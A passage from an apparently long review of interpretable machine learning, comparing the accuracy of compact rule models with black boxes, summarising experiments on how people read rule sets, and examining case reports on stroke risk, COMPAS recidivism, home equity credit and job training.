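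Billa and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict the difference in F1 between two methods from these properties. It rarely did better than always predicting the average difference. They conclude that analysts have to try several methods on their own data. The poor predictions may be partly due to noise. If two methods are almost equally good on most datasets, which one scores higher is due to chance, so no property of the data can predict it.

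The order was much clearer for numeric targets. EBMs came first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), IGANN and polynomial regression, and then by simpler methods such as ordinary trees. More flexible models gained more here than in classification. In Soegeng and colleagues' results, too, TabM's largest leads over TT-Sparse were on numeric targets.

Billa and colleagues' comparison of the two tree learners comes closest to measuring the drawbacks of compactness. GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the ordinary greedy learner with only slightly lower F1, but training took about 100 times as long, which they call part of an "interpretability tax". The extra time comes from the exact search, because other methods find sparse models quickly. In their own experiments, the lasso trained fast and used far fewer features than ordinary linear regression. FERL's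 compact version also trained in less than 0.15 seconds on each of ten datasets.

### The disputed trade-off

Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2026) studied mainly additive models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. Billa and colleagues describe the study's results as strong evidence against the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. They also point out that it used a narrow selection of datasets, and they find it counter-intuitive that decision trees scored low on its interpretability criteria.

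A reader can look at an additive model's curve for age without caring how many steps it has. But if the curve is written as rules, each step becomes a weighted rule with one condition, so eight curves with 30 steps each become 240 rules. Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion therefore supports additive models as an alternative to black boxes, but it doesn't show that a set of five rules can match a black box.

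Boosted stumps are additive models, because each stump tests one feature. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, a model of 15 stumps had the lowest average error at 1,200 rows. All eight datasets in that survey come from Kruschel and colleagues' collection. On data of this kind, very small additive models seem to lose little accuracy compared with larger interpretable models.

### Agreements and contradictions

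Models that add up evidence did well in all four comparisons. TT-Sparse, RuleFit and GLRM had the best average ranks on Soegeng and colleagues' two-class datasets, and the four most accurate learners in Kumar and colleagues' table all sum weighted rules or trees. FIGS was the best of the rule and tree methods compared with FERL, and EBMs led in Billa and colleagues' comparison. However, adding up evidence doesn't guarantee a high rank, since RRL also uses weighted formulas and ranked below CLASSY's lists.

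This advantage complicates the use of rule counts. The reader of a weighted model may have to add up the weights of several rules to get one prediction. Some of the accuracy of small weighted models comes from this addition, which the rule count does not measure.

A learner's ranking can depend heavily on the study. GOSDT, for example, came last among nine learners on Soegeng and colleagues' two-class datasets, while Billa and colleagues found it nearly as good as ordinary trees. The GOSDT tree that Soegeng and colleagues print gives only classes, which is a disadvantage for AUC but not for F1. Unlike Soegeng and colleagues, Billa and colleagues did not compare GOSDT with weighted rule learners.

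Optimised rule lists had equally mixed results. CORELS was the second-best rule learner in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, but SamRuLe, which applies the same kind of exact search to a sample of the rows, was the least accurate method in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's table. Twelve of their 30 datasets have three or more classes, and short rule lists handle many classes poorly. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also reimplemented SamRuLe themselves, and their version may not perform as well as the original.

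The choice of datasets probably explains most of the disagreement about whether interpretable models lose accuracy. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez report results for each dataset separately, so the datasets can be grouped by subject. On nine datasets about credit applicants, common illnesses and contraception, FERL's deep version was on average only 0.6 points more accurate than its medium version, and on one heart disease dataset it was 4.6 points worse. On eight recognition tasks, such as identifying handwritten digits, spoken vowels or types of land in satellite images, the deep version was 6.9 points more accurate.

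Researchers will find a clear trade-off between model size and accuracy if they test datasets of the second kind, but little loss of accuracy from using small models if they test mostly the first kind. Most proposed uses of readable rules, in medicine, lending and criminal justice, resemble the first kind.

### From five rules to fifty

None of these studies compared the same learner under limits of five and fifty rules with everything else unchanged, so the benefit of the additional rules has to be estimated from comparisons that also changed something else.

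FERL's average accuracy rose by 1.4 points, from 77.8% with 6 rules to 79.2% with 43. But the 43-rule version also learned its own cut points, which could account for much of the gain. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez adjusted the boundaries of the fuzzy categories in compact trees without adding rules, accuracy rose by an average of 1.0 points, although the median change was zero.

The next step, from 43 to 143 rules, seems to bring a larger gain of 4.0 points, but here too another change contributed. The deep version uses evidence only from the leaves of its tree, while the compact version also uses the nodes above them. Including those nodes in the deep version lowered its accuracy from 83.2% to 80.6%. When both versions pooled evidence this way, the 100 additional rules added only about 1.4 points.

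In Kumar and colleagues' survey, most of the reduction in error came with fewer than ten rules. The greedy list with at most five rules had an error of 24.2%, SLIPPER with about eight had 22.0%, and RuleFit with up to 30 had 21.8%. With 2,000 training rows, SLIPPER had the lowest error and averaged 8.9 rules, while the versions of CLIPPER averaged 9.6 to 17.4. Similarly, in Rückert's older results, CN2 with about 40 rules was hardly more accurate than RIPPER with about four.

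Together, these results suggest that going from about five rules to about fifty raises accuracy by one or two percentage points on an average public dataset. This estimate is rough, because a better search or a different way of combining rules can change accuracy by more than that in a rule set of the same size. For noisy outcomes such as loan repayment or common illnesses, the gain is probably below one point, and with only a few hundred training rows, the extra rules may reduce accuracy.

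The gain can be many times larger for recognition tasks. If each rule predicts one class, five rules and a default can predict at most six of the ten digits, so their accuracy on a balanced set can't exceed about 60%. FERL's medium version, which is limited to 50 rules, recognised 77.5% of the digits in one dataset, and the deep version recognised 90.9%.

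## Experiments on how people read rules

Increasing the number of rules from about five to about fifty makes a model slightly more accurate on an average dataset. People who prefer the smaller model usually argue that it is easier to understand. Experiments with readers can test this, but understanding involves several abilities, and a change that slows readers down may not cause more mistakes.

### What researchers ask readers to do

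Suppose a lender uses a rule set to decide loan applications. In a simulation task, readers get the rules and one applicant, and work out the decision. In a verification task, they also get a proposed decision and check whether it follows from the rules. In a counterfactual task, they judge whether changing one fact about the applicant, such as income, would change the decision. Researchers record errors and response times, and often ask how easy the task felt.

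Other experiments test whether people find a rule believable. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish this plausibility from comprehensibility in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. In their terms, one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, anyone can apply a model that always predicts the most common class, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

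### Rules about aliens

The most detailed evidence on size comes from Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote rule sets by hand about aliens' food preferences and medicines for alien patients, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The food decisions represented low risk and the medical ones high risk, but both used the same logic.

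One line recommended "spices, or vegetables and grains" if the alien was calm, or if it was nodding and the weather was sunny. A dictionary beside the rules listed bagels, for example, as grains. The condition and the recommendation in each line were therefore both formulas, whereas an ordinary classification rule predicts a single class.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. They analysed the answers of 367. Almost all the others had failed the practice questions, so the results come from people who could already use such rules. Every participant did all three tasks.

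In each domain, one experiment varied the number of lines and the number of terms in each recommendation. A second introduced new concepts, which half of the rule sets named and the other half wrote out in full wherever they applied. An example from an earlier round of this research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), has a line that defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", so that a later line can refer to "windy". A third experiment varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules.

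The table gives the estimated effect on response time, counting only correct answers.

| Change | Medicines | Recipes | Over the whole range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line (2 to 10 tested) | +1.2 s | +1.0 s | 8–9 s |
| One more term in each recommendation (2 or 5 tested) | +2.4 s | +1.6 s | 5–7 s |
| One more new concept (1 to 5 tested) | +6.0 s | +5.9 s | 24 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s | – |
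| One more repetition (2 to 5 tested) | +1.9 s | +0.9 s | 3–6 s |

New concepts slowed readers far more than additional lines did. Repetition had no significant effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a slowdown of three seconds per repetition. The effects of lines and terms were significant in only one domain, and the paper's text and regression table are inconsistent about which one. Narayanan and colleagues had also found that lines and new concepts slowed readers more than repetition did, though they tested only verification.

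Readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when definitions were written out than when they were replaced by named concepts, although Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time. This is possibly because readers have to find and combine two lines to use a named concept. Each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so a familiar concept shared by many rules might still save time. Layered formulas may also be slower to read, since they use intermediate results to keep their condition counts low.

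Reading time seems to depend on the total number of terms, however they are divided into lines. The sets in the size experiment averaged 5.7 lines, so one more term per recommendation added about 5.7 terms in total, at 0.3 to 0.4 seconds each. One more line added 3.5 recommendation terms on average, at about 0.3 seconds each. This pattern favours total size over rule count as a measure, but only indirectly, because the terms were in the recommendations. Lage and colleagues varied the recommendations because readers could quickly scan the conditions for relevant facts, so the main experiments didn't test rule length in the usual sense, the number of conditions in a rule.

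### Accuracy and the type of question

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The clearest trend was for longer recommendations. For readers who start at 90% accuracy, the estimates imply that three more terms per recommendation would lower accuracy to about 86%. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mainly took more time. In their pilot studies, time pressure greatly reduced accuracy, so larger rule sets might cause more errors among readers in a hurry.

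The type of question mattered more than the size of the rule set. In the size experiments, a counterfactual question took 14 to 21 seconds longer than a simulation question, while going from two lines to ten added less time. If readers answer 90% of simulation questions correctly, the estimates imply that they answer 62% to 69% of counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Someone who can apply a rule set may therefore still struggle to see which change would have altered a decision, which may be what a rejected loan applicant cares about most.

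Workers' difficulty ratings rose with their response times. On a five-point scale, adding eight lines raised the rating by 0.4 points, and adding four concepts raised it by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The ratings may partly reflect how workers were paid, since those who finished faster earned more per hour.

### The claimed limit of 50 conditions

Soegeng and colleagues write that studies suggest rule sets with a complexity above 50 become "functionally unintelligible", and they use this limit to judge TT-Sparse and its competitors. They cite the conference version of the alien experiments, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

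The technical report on these experiments gives no such limit. Its regressions assume that each additional line or term adds the same amount of time, so they can't show a size at which understanding drops sharply. The conference version describes the same set sizes, from two to ten lines with two or five terms in each recommendation. The largest set had 10 × 5 = 50 recommendation terms, which may be where the number comes from, but these terms aren't conditions. No set had more than 50 of them, so the experiments couldn't show what happens above 50.

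A count of 40, or one above 50, therefore doesn't establish whether people can understand a model. Readers of a TT-Sparse model also have to add up weights, which the alien rules didn't require. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people simulated longer housing-price models less accurately.

### Sets, lists, trees and tables

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how well people could interpret their rule sets compared with Bayesian rule lists. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reports that people interpreted the sets faster and more accurately. The task was to describe which cases belong to a class, which is harder with a list because each later rule applies only when all the earlier ones do not. The advantage of sets may not extend to predicting a single case, since the reader of a list can stop at the first rule that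 holds. The two models also came from different learning algorithms, so the content of the rules may have affected the result as well as their form.

In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared how well people read decision tables, trees and rules for credit scoring. Readers performed best with tables, which lay out combinations of conditions in a grid. They answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that size had a weaker effect in parts of the study, and that the study doesn't report whether participants knew anything about credit.

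Other comparisons favoured different formats. In a 1992 study, trees supported decisions better than tables. In another study, if-then-else text worked better than trees or tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a particular action. One explanation, called cognitive fit, is that a format helps when it suits the question. Trees show how conditions are related, while tables make it easy to look up a single case.

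Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, tested three models that make identical predictions. The task was to decide whether a vehicle approaching a military checkpoint was hostile. The shortest model was a fast-and-frugal tree, which can stop after any question and is equivalent to this rule list:

if there is more than one occupant, then civilian; else if the vehicle does not slow down, then hostile; else if there is another sign of a threat, then hostile; else civilian

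The second model was a complete tree, which required answering all three questions every time. The third was a table that listed the risk for all eight combinations of answers, with the instruction to shoot if the risk was above 50%. The researchers assigned 62 people to each model, almost all without military experience. Participants watched simulated vehicles approach and had about 17 to 28 seconds to classify each one before it arrived. They practised until they had classified every combination correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials. Later they had to reproduce the model from memory in a test they had not expected.

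| Measure | Fast-and-frugal tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of practice trials | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median total time spent on feedback | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Mean error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Participants with perfect recall | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The fast-and-frugal tree, which contains three tests to the complete tree's seven, did better on every measure. All the effects are described as large in the abstract, but in the paper's analyses the effects on errors are rated small or small to medium, and those on learning small to medium-large. Across the eight combinations, a reader needs an average of 1.75 tests per vehicle with the fast-and-frugal tree and three with the complete tree. Among people trained on the model, the shorter tree reduced errors by only 2.5 percentage points.

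Recall differed much more, and size explains only part of the difference. The complete tree and the table both show eight combinations, yet far more people remembered the tree perfectly. The percentages and the separate instruction may have made the table harder to remember.

### The same rules in a different layout

In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) varied only the appearance of a fixed set of 18 rules about diabetes risk. The rules used eight features and had at most three conditions each. Some of the 338 online participants saw the rules as ordinary text, in which a feature could appear anywhere in a line. The others saw a grid with one column per feature and the values written as words, drawn as coloured marks, or both.

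In the first task, readers had to find the most common prediction among rules that matched a partial description, such as a person with high calcium. They took over 40 seconds on average with ordinary text and about 19 seconds less with any of the grids. In the second task, they were given a prediction and had to find the most common value of a feature. Grids with words saved 7 seconds compared with ordinary text, and grids with coloured marks saved 11. Accuracy differed by at most three percentage points between ordinary text and any grid.

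The four versions have the same number of rules and conditions. At the rates measured in the alien experiments, it would take roughly 16 to 19 additional lines to slow a reader by 19 seconds. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that a better layout can save a reader as much time as removing many rules. In the first task, readers answered almost all questions correctly with a rule set of up to 54 conditions, which is some evidence against a sharp limit near 50.

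In a pilot study, participants could guess answers from what they knew about diabetes, without paying much attention to the rules. Yuan and colleagues therefore replaced feature names such as "age" and "BMI" with names of minerals such as "magnesium" and "calcium". This made the experiment a better test of reading, but real users have knowledge of the subject, which can help them interpret a rule or lead them to overlook one that contradicts their expectations.

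### When longer rules seem more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people which of two rules was more plausible. Each pair contained a shorter and a longer rule that made the same prediction and covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the shorter rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the longer rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants came from the United States, Britain and Canada and needed no expertise.

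The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the difference in length and the stated preference. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
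| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |

People significantly preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and did not significantly prefer shorter rules on any dataset. However, the strongest correlation is based on only ten pairs of rules, and much of it could be due to people distrusting smell as the only evidence that a mushroom is safe.

Some participants may have misread "and". In "she invited friends and colleagues", the word joins two groups, but in a rule it requires both conditions to hold for the same case. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with new participants, who first had to recognise in an entry quiz that a rule with contradictory conditions was implausible. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer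 rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. This fits the idea that misreading "and" caused part of the preference, though the harder quiz may also have selected more careful readers.

The conjunction fallacy is the main psychological explanation proposed for why longer rules can seem more convincing. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of participants thought a woman with a history of activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail makes the description more representative of her, and extra conditions may make a rule more convincing in the same way.

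The analogy with the bank-teller problem is limited because a rule's extra conditions are evidence for its prediction and can make that prediction more probable. The extra detail in the bank-teller problem is part of what people are judging, so it can only lower the probability. A mushroom with four reassuring features, for example, may be safer than a mushroom with one. The longer rules in the experiment were mostly no more accurate than the shorter ones, but participants didn't know that, so their preference for longer rules wasn't necessarily a mistake.

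In another experiment, people saw how accurate each film rule was and how many films it covered. They preferred more accurate rules, but coverage had no significant effect on their preferences. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the longer one for 53% of 55 films. The standard errors are about 1.6 and 6.7 percentage points, so the difference is too small to show that the longer rule is more accurate. Longer rules often have slightly higher accuracy on fewer cases, and readers who ignore coverage will tend to trust them too much.

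These results are about whether people accept rules, and participants didn't have to apply them. Each question compared two individual rules, so the study doesn't show whether people prefer a model with more rules.

Prior knowledge may affect how people judge whole models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, in which 100 students compared models for two datasets. The students found larger models easier to understand for labour negotiations, which they probably knew something about, and smaller ones easier to understand for prescribing contact lenses. In an older study, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every feature. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* reports a user study of five common algorithms on four datasets, which found that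 the trade-off between performance and perceived explainability was much less gradual than people usually assume and depended on the situation.

Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made users rely on the system too much. Short explanations or none at all prevented this overreliance but reduced trust.

### Choosing a size measure

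These experiments don't show how many rules a doctor or loan officer can work with. Lage and colleagues wrote their rule sets by hand, Keller and colleagues used only three features, and most participants were lay people who spent less than a minute on each question. An expert who uses the same model every day may learn to work with a much larger one than these participants could. One of the main reasons to want a readable model is to find its mistakes, such as the TT-Sparse rule that treats low cholesterol as a risk, but none of the main experiments asked readers to do this.

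Within these limits, rule count alone is a poor measure of reading effort. Lines with longer recommendations took longer, so a better default is to count everything the reader has to process, which for classification rules is the total number of conditions. The number of definitions of intermediate concepts should be reported separately, since each new concept took about as long to process as five or six additional lines.

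The choice should also depend on the model's purpose. The total number of conditions matters most to someone who has to check or memorise the whole model, while someone who wants to understand one decision is more affected by the number of conditions to read for that case. There is less support for penalising overlap to save reading time, because repetition had little measurable effect. Such penalties may still be useful when overlapping rules make different predictions, which the alien experiments didn't test.

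No single weighting of rules, conditions and concepts is likely to suit every application. Lage et al., in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, let people's performance guide the search for a model instead of fixing a size measure in advance. The results suggested that different measures suit different datasets. A designer with several models of similar accuracy could therefore use the counts to make a shortlist, then test the shortlisted models with the people who will use them.

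## Case reports from medicine, credit and criminal justice

In the best-known case reports on compact rule models, researchers usually fit a model to past records from a real decision problem and compare its accuracy with that of an existing tool. They do not test the model with its intended users.

### Stroke risk

Doctors use a score called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke, mini-stroke or blood clot. As an alternative, Letham and colleagues built a Bayesian rule list, whose prior favours few and short rules. They used insurance claims from 12,586 patients in Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes, 14% of whom had a stroke in the year after their diagnosis. The candidate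 predictors were 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, as well as age and sex.

One of the resulting lists has six rules with eight conditions in total, plus a default:

- if paralysed on one side and over 60, then the stroke risk is 58.9%
- else if cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke), then 47.8%
- else if earlier mini-stroke, then 23.8%
- else if blocked or narrowed carotid artery, then 15.8%
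- else if altered state of consciousness and over 60, then 16.0%
- else if aged 70 or under, then 4.6%
- else 8.7%

A 65-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure has two points under CHADS2, and so does a 65-year-old who has had a mini-stroke. But the rule list gives the first a stroke risk of 4.6% and the second 23.8%.

The table shows AUC on held-out patients. CHA2DS2-VASc is an updated version of CHADS2 with three more risk factors.

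| Model | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.701 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |

The list did better than both clinical scores and came within 0.02 of the random forest. Among men, though, it beat CHADS2 by only 0.008, much less than the variation between test folds, and trailed the random forest by 0.035.

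The comparison with CHADS2 also favours the list. Letham and colleagues trained the list on patients from the same database as the test patients, while the points in CHADS2 were fixed in advance and calibrated on 1,733 other people. A fairer test would have refitted the points for the same five factors to the Medicaid data. Treatment may also have made CHADS2 look less accurate than it is, because doctors may have given patients with high scores drugs that prevented strokes.

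Letham and colleagues judged the list's readability by its size, comparing its seven entries with the five and eight factors in the clinical scores. They didn't ask doctors to read it, and they tested it only on past claims.

### Recidivism and the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its formula is secret, and its questionnaire has more than 130 questions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed records from Broward County, Florida, and argued that the score was biased against Black defendants. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) used 6,907 of these records to test whether a short rule list could predict new charges within two years as well as COMPAS.

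Their learner, CORELS, finds a list that is provably optimal on the training data for a given penalty per rule. It produced the arrest model that Rudin uses as an example, with three rules and five conditions. Lists of this kind averaged 66.5% accuracy on held-out records, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Eight other learners, including random forests, did not differ significantly from CORELS. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences as features, CORELS found an even shorter list:

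if more than three priors, then yes; else if under 25 and two or three priors, then yes; else no

This list has three conditions, was the same in all ten folds, and had similar accuracy.

Angelino and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what value COMPAS adds. Their comparison of COMPAS with CORELS has two weaknesses. They counted any COMPAS score of 5 or more, on a scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction of a new charge, but accuracy at one cutoff doesn't measure how well all ten levels rank people by risk. CORELS was also trained on outcomes from the same county, while the COMPAS scores were assigned before those outcomes were known. COMPAS might do better with a cutoff or formula fitted to local data.

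Neither the three-rule list nor COMPAS is very accurate. Slightly under half of the people in these records were charged again, so predicting that no one would be is right about 55% of the time. Each model makes only about a quarter fewer errors than that. The result is good evidence that COMPAS's secret formula brought no visible gain in accuracy here, but it doesn't show that the list is accurate enough to decide who gets bail.

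COMPAS and the rule list both wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black people than for white people, and missed new charges more often for white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history could explain these differences, since Black people in the data averaged 4.4 earlier crimes and white people 2.6. But similar error rates don't show that COMPAS works like the list, because two models that each classify 66% of people correctly can disagree on as many as 68% of them. Records of earlier offences and new charges also depend on whom the police arrest, so a list that never mentions race can still reproduce a bias in policing.

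Angelino and colleagues leave open whether their lists are fair, but argue that people can debate fairness more easily when they can see the model. They call the lists "short and easy to understand" but report no test with judges or defendants. They say the lists can't be used to make policy, because the lists aren't causal models and don't account for the different harms of false positives and false negatives.

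In a second application, Angelino and colleagues used CORELS to predict whether police in New York will find a weapon when they search someone. Officers found one in only 3.3% of 325,800 cases, so a model that always predicted "no weapon" would be almost 97% accurate but find no weapons. They therefore measured the share of weapons found. Rule lists with about five rules found at least half of the weapons by selecting fewer than 25% of the cases, while an existing three-feature points score had to select more than 30% to find a similar share. On a smaller dataset of the same kind, logistic regression and two other methods found more weapons than CORELS but also selected more unarmed people, so which model is better depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

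### Home equity loans

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public challenge to build accurate and explainable models for home equity lines of credit (HELOC). It released data on about 10,000 applicants and asked entrants to predict whether each would fall at least 90 days behind on payments. FICO named winners from IBM, Duke University and New York University.

One IBM approach to these data uses column generation, which searches for useful rules without listing all possible ones. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) reports two rules for approving applications that are together 71% accurate. But the algorithm learned them from the entire dataset, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy on new applicants. In Qiao and colleagues' tests on held-out rows, column generation produced about one rule with two conditions and was about two percentage points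 less accurate than a six-layer neural network.

The data may explain why the gap is so small. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an entry in the challenge, notes that the two classes are balanced and that each of the 23 features is meaningful by itself. On such data, most algorithms perform almost equally well. The features were already useful summaries of long credit histories, such as a count of accounts in good standing. A learner that started from raw transactions would have to find those summaries itself.

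Results for the same algorithm on other data suggest that the gap wouldn't be small everywhere. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) measured size as the number of rules plus the total number of conditions. On the Magic telescope data, its rule sets were 85.3% accurate and a random forest 86.6%, but the rule sets had an average size of 93. Rule sets from alternating minimisation, the method of Su and colleagues, had an average size of 11.5, which most people would call compact. They were 80.7% accurate, about six points below the random forest.

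FICO had people assess the explanations, but not the people affected by the decisions. The winning team scored highest in an evaluation of how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the subject and how long they took to go through. In IBM's tutorial for its AI Explainability 360 toolkit, the rule models are likewise meant for the data scientist who checks a model before deployment, while loan officers and customers are separate audiences.

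Rejected applicants may find even two rules hard to use. The two-rule set has only two possible explanations for an approval, one for each rule, but seven for a denial, because a denied applicant must fail both rules and can do so in several ways. The 2020 study used the rules to generate artificial decisions and explanations for another experiment, not to decide on real loans. Hyundai Capital Services, however, has deployed an automated system that optimises its rules for approving loans.

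### Finding groups that benefit more from job training

Chiu used rule sets to describe groups for whom a treatment works better than average. The data come from a trial of Job Corps, a US training programme for people aged 16 to 24, which randomly assigned eligible applicants to a group that could enrol or a group that couldn't. Chiu used the 7,830 people with complete data. A causal forest, an ensemble of trees that estimates how much a treatment changes each person's outcome, first estimated the effect on weekly earnings three years later. A search then looked for the rule set with the highest value of

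(share of people covered)^α × average effect in the group, rescaled

The user chooses α. Suppose one rule set covers 20% of people with a rescaled effect of 0.8, and another covers 80% with an effect of 0.4. At α = 0.25 the smaller group scores higher, 0.53 against 0.38. At α = 1 the larger group scores higher, 0.32 against 0.16. Trying many values of α gives a Pareto front of group size and effect size.

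Chiu caps rule length and total conditions in advance, and argues that these caps are more selective than a limit on tree depth. The rule set (Z AND Y AND X) OR (Z AND Y AND W) has six conditions but requires a tree four levels deep, and a depth limit that allows this tree also allows trees with 16 leaves.

Chiu compared the rule sets with policy trees of two and four levels, which choose whom to treat to maximise the total benefit. The rule sets offered many more trade-offs between group size and effect size. On the 30% of people held out for testing, the rule sets' estimated effects were close to those on the training data, and only the two-level tree did noticeably worse. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chiu fitted the causal forest before splitting the data, so the test group's outcomes had already influenced the estimates that guided the search.

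Testing such rules is harder than testing a classifier. Nobody can observe the same person's earnings both with and without the programme, so accuracy cannot be calculated. Researchers can only take the people a rule set covers and compare average earnings between the two randomly assigned groups. A rule set that covers 10% of the test data leaves about 235 people for this comparison. The smallest groups covered by rule sets had effects at most twice the average, which was too small a gain to make up for the smaller sample. The rule sets most likely to show a significant effect covered more than 80% of people, so they did little to narrow down who should get the training.

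Chiu doesn't report the rules or the values of the two caps, so readers can't judge how readable the rules are. The study reanalyses an old trial, and no programme used the rules to select applicants.

### Two policy problems with a less clear result

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured models' accuracy and people's understanding of them on two public policy problems. The first was predicting which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The second was predicting which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. They excluded recidivism prediction on ethical grounds.

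The table gives precision among the top-ranked quarter of cases as well as overall accuracy, on the assumption that the school could tutor, and the assessors could inspect, only a quarter of cases.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
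| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The best black box was only about one point more accurate overall than the best interpretable model on each problem. For the inspections, however, its precision was seven points higher, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown. If assessors inspected a quarter of the houses, using the black box would send them to about 380 more houses above the price limit.

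Bell and colleagues didn't test rule sets or rule lists. The closest model they tested was the decision tree, and on the student data its accuracy was seven points lower than that of boosted trees and its precision was 19 points lower. Logistic regression nearly matched boosted trees on that data, but it gives a weight to each feature and isn't a small set of rules.

To test understanding, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. Each person saw one black box and one interpretable model, predicted the output for a case, and named the model's most important feature. Performance didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of model, and participants found the interpretable models more confusing. Many people who saw the tree wrongly chose the feature at the top as the most important.

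This doesn't show that people understand black boxes as well as short rules. Participants answered one question of each type per model, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the question about the most important feature confused some of them. The black box in this test was the random forest, which was no more precise than the decision tree on the housing data, so the study didn't test whether people could understand the model with the seven-point lead. But it shows that designers can't assume a model is readable because of its type, as the reports on stroke and recidivism largely did.

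### Which cases researchers publish

On the Broward County records, three rules predicted as well as a random forest. One such case is enough to refute the claim that accurate prediction always requires a complicated model. But published cases don't show how often small models do this well, because researchers are more likely to write up a problem when the small model works.

Suppose researchers try 100 problems and a small rule set is accurate enough for 30 of them. If they publish 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers see 24 successes and 7 failures. The published success rate is then 77%, although the true rate is 30%.

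The designers of the stroke and recidivism models chose the comparators and accuracy measures themselves, which is another source of bias besides the choice of cases. Cynthia Rudin, a prominent critic of black-box models, co-authored both reports. The results may still be correct, but the two reports are not independent evidence about how often small models suffice.

Comparisons over many datasets reduce this problem if researchers fix the selection rules in advance, as Billa and colleagues did, but these comparisons usually lack a real decision and reader. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) object in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* that most proposed explanation methods rely on benchmark data, without a clear use or an intended user. Researchers would get a better estimate by choosing a set of real decision problems before fitting any models, then reporting the results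 for all of them, including tests with the people who make those decisions.
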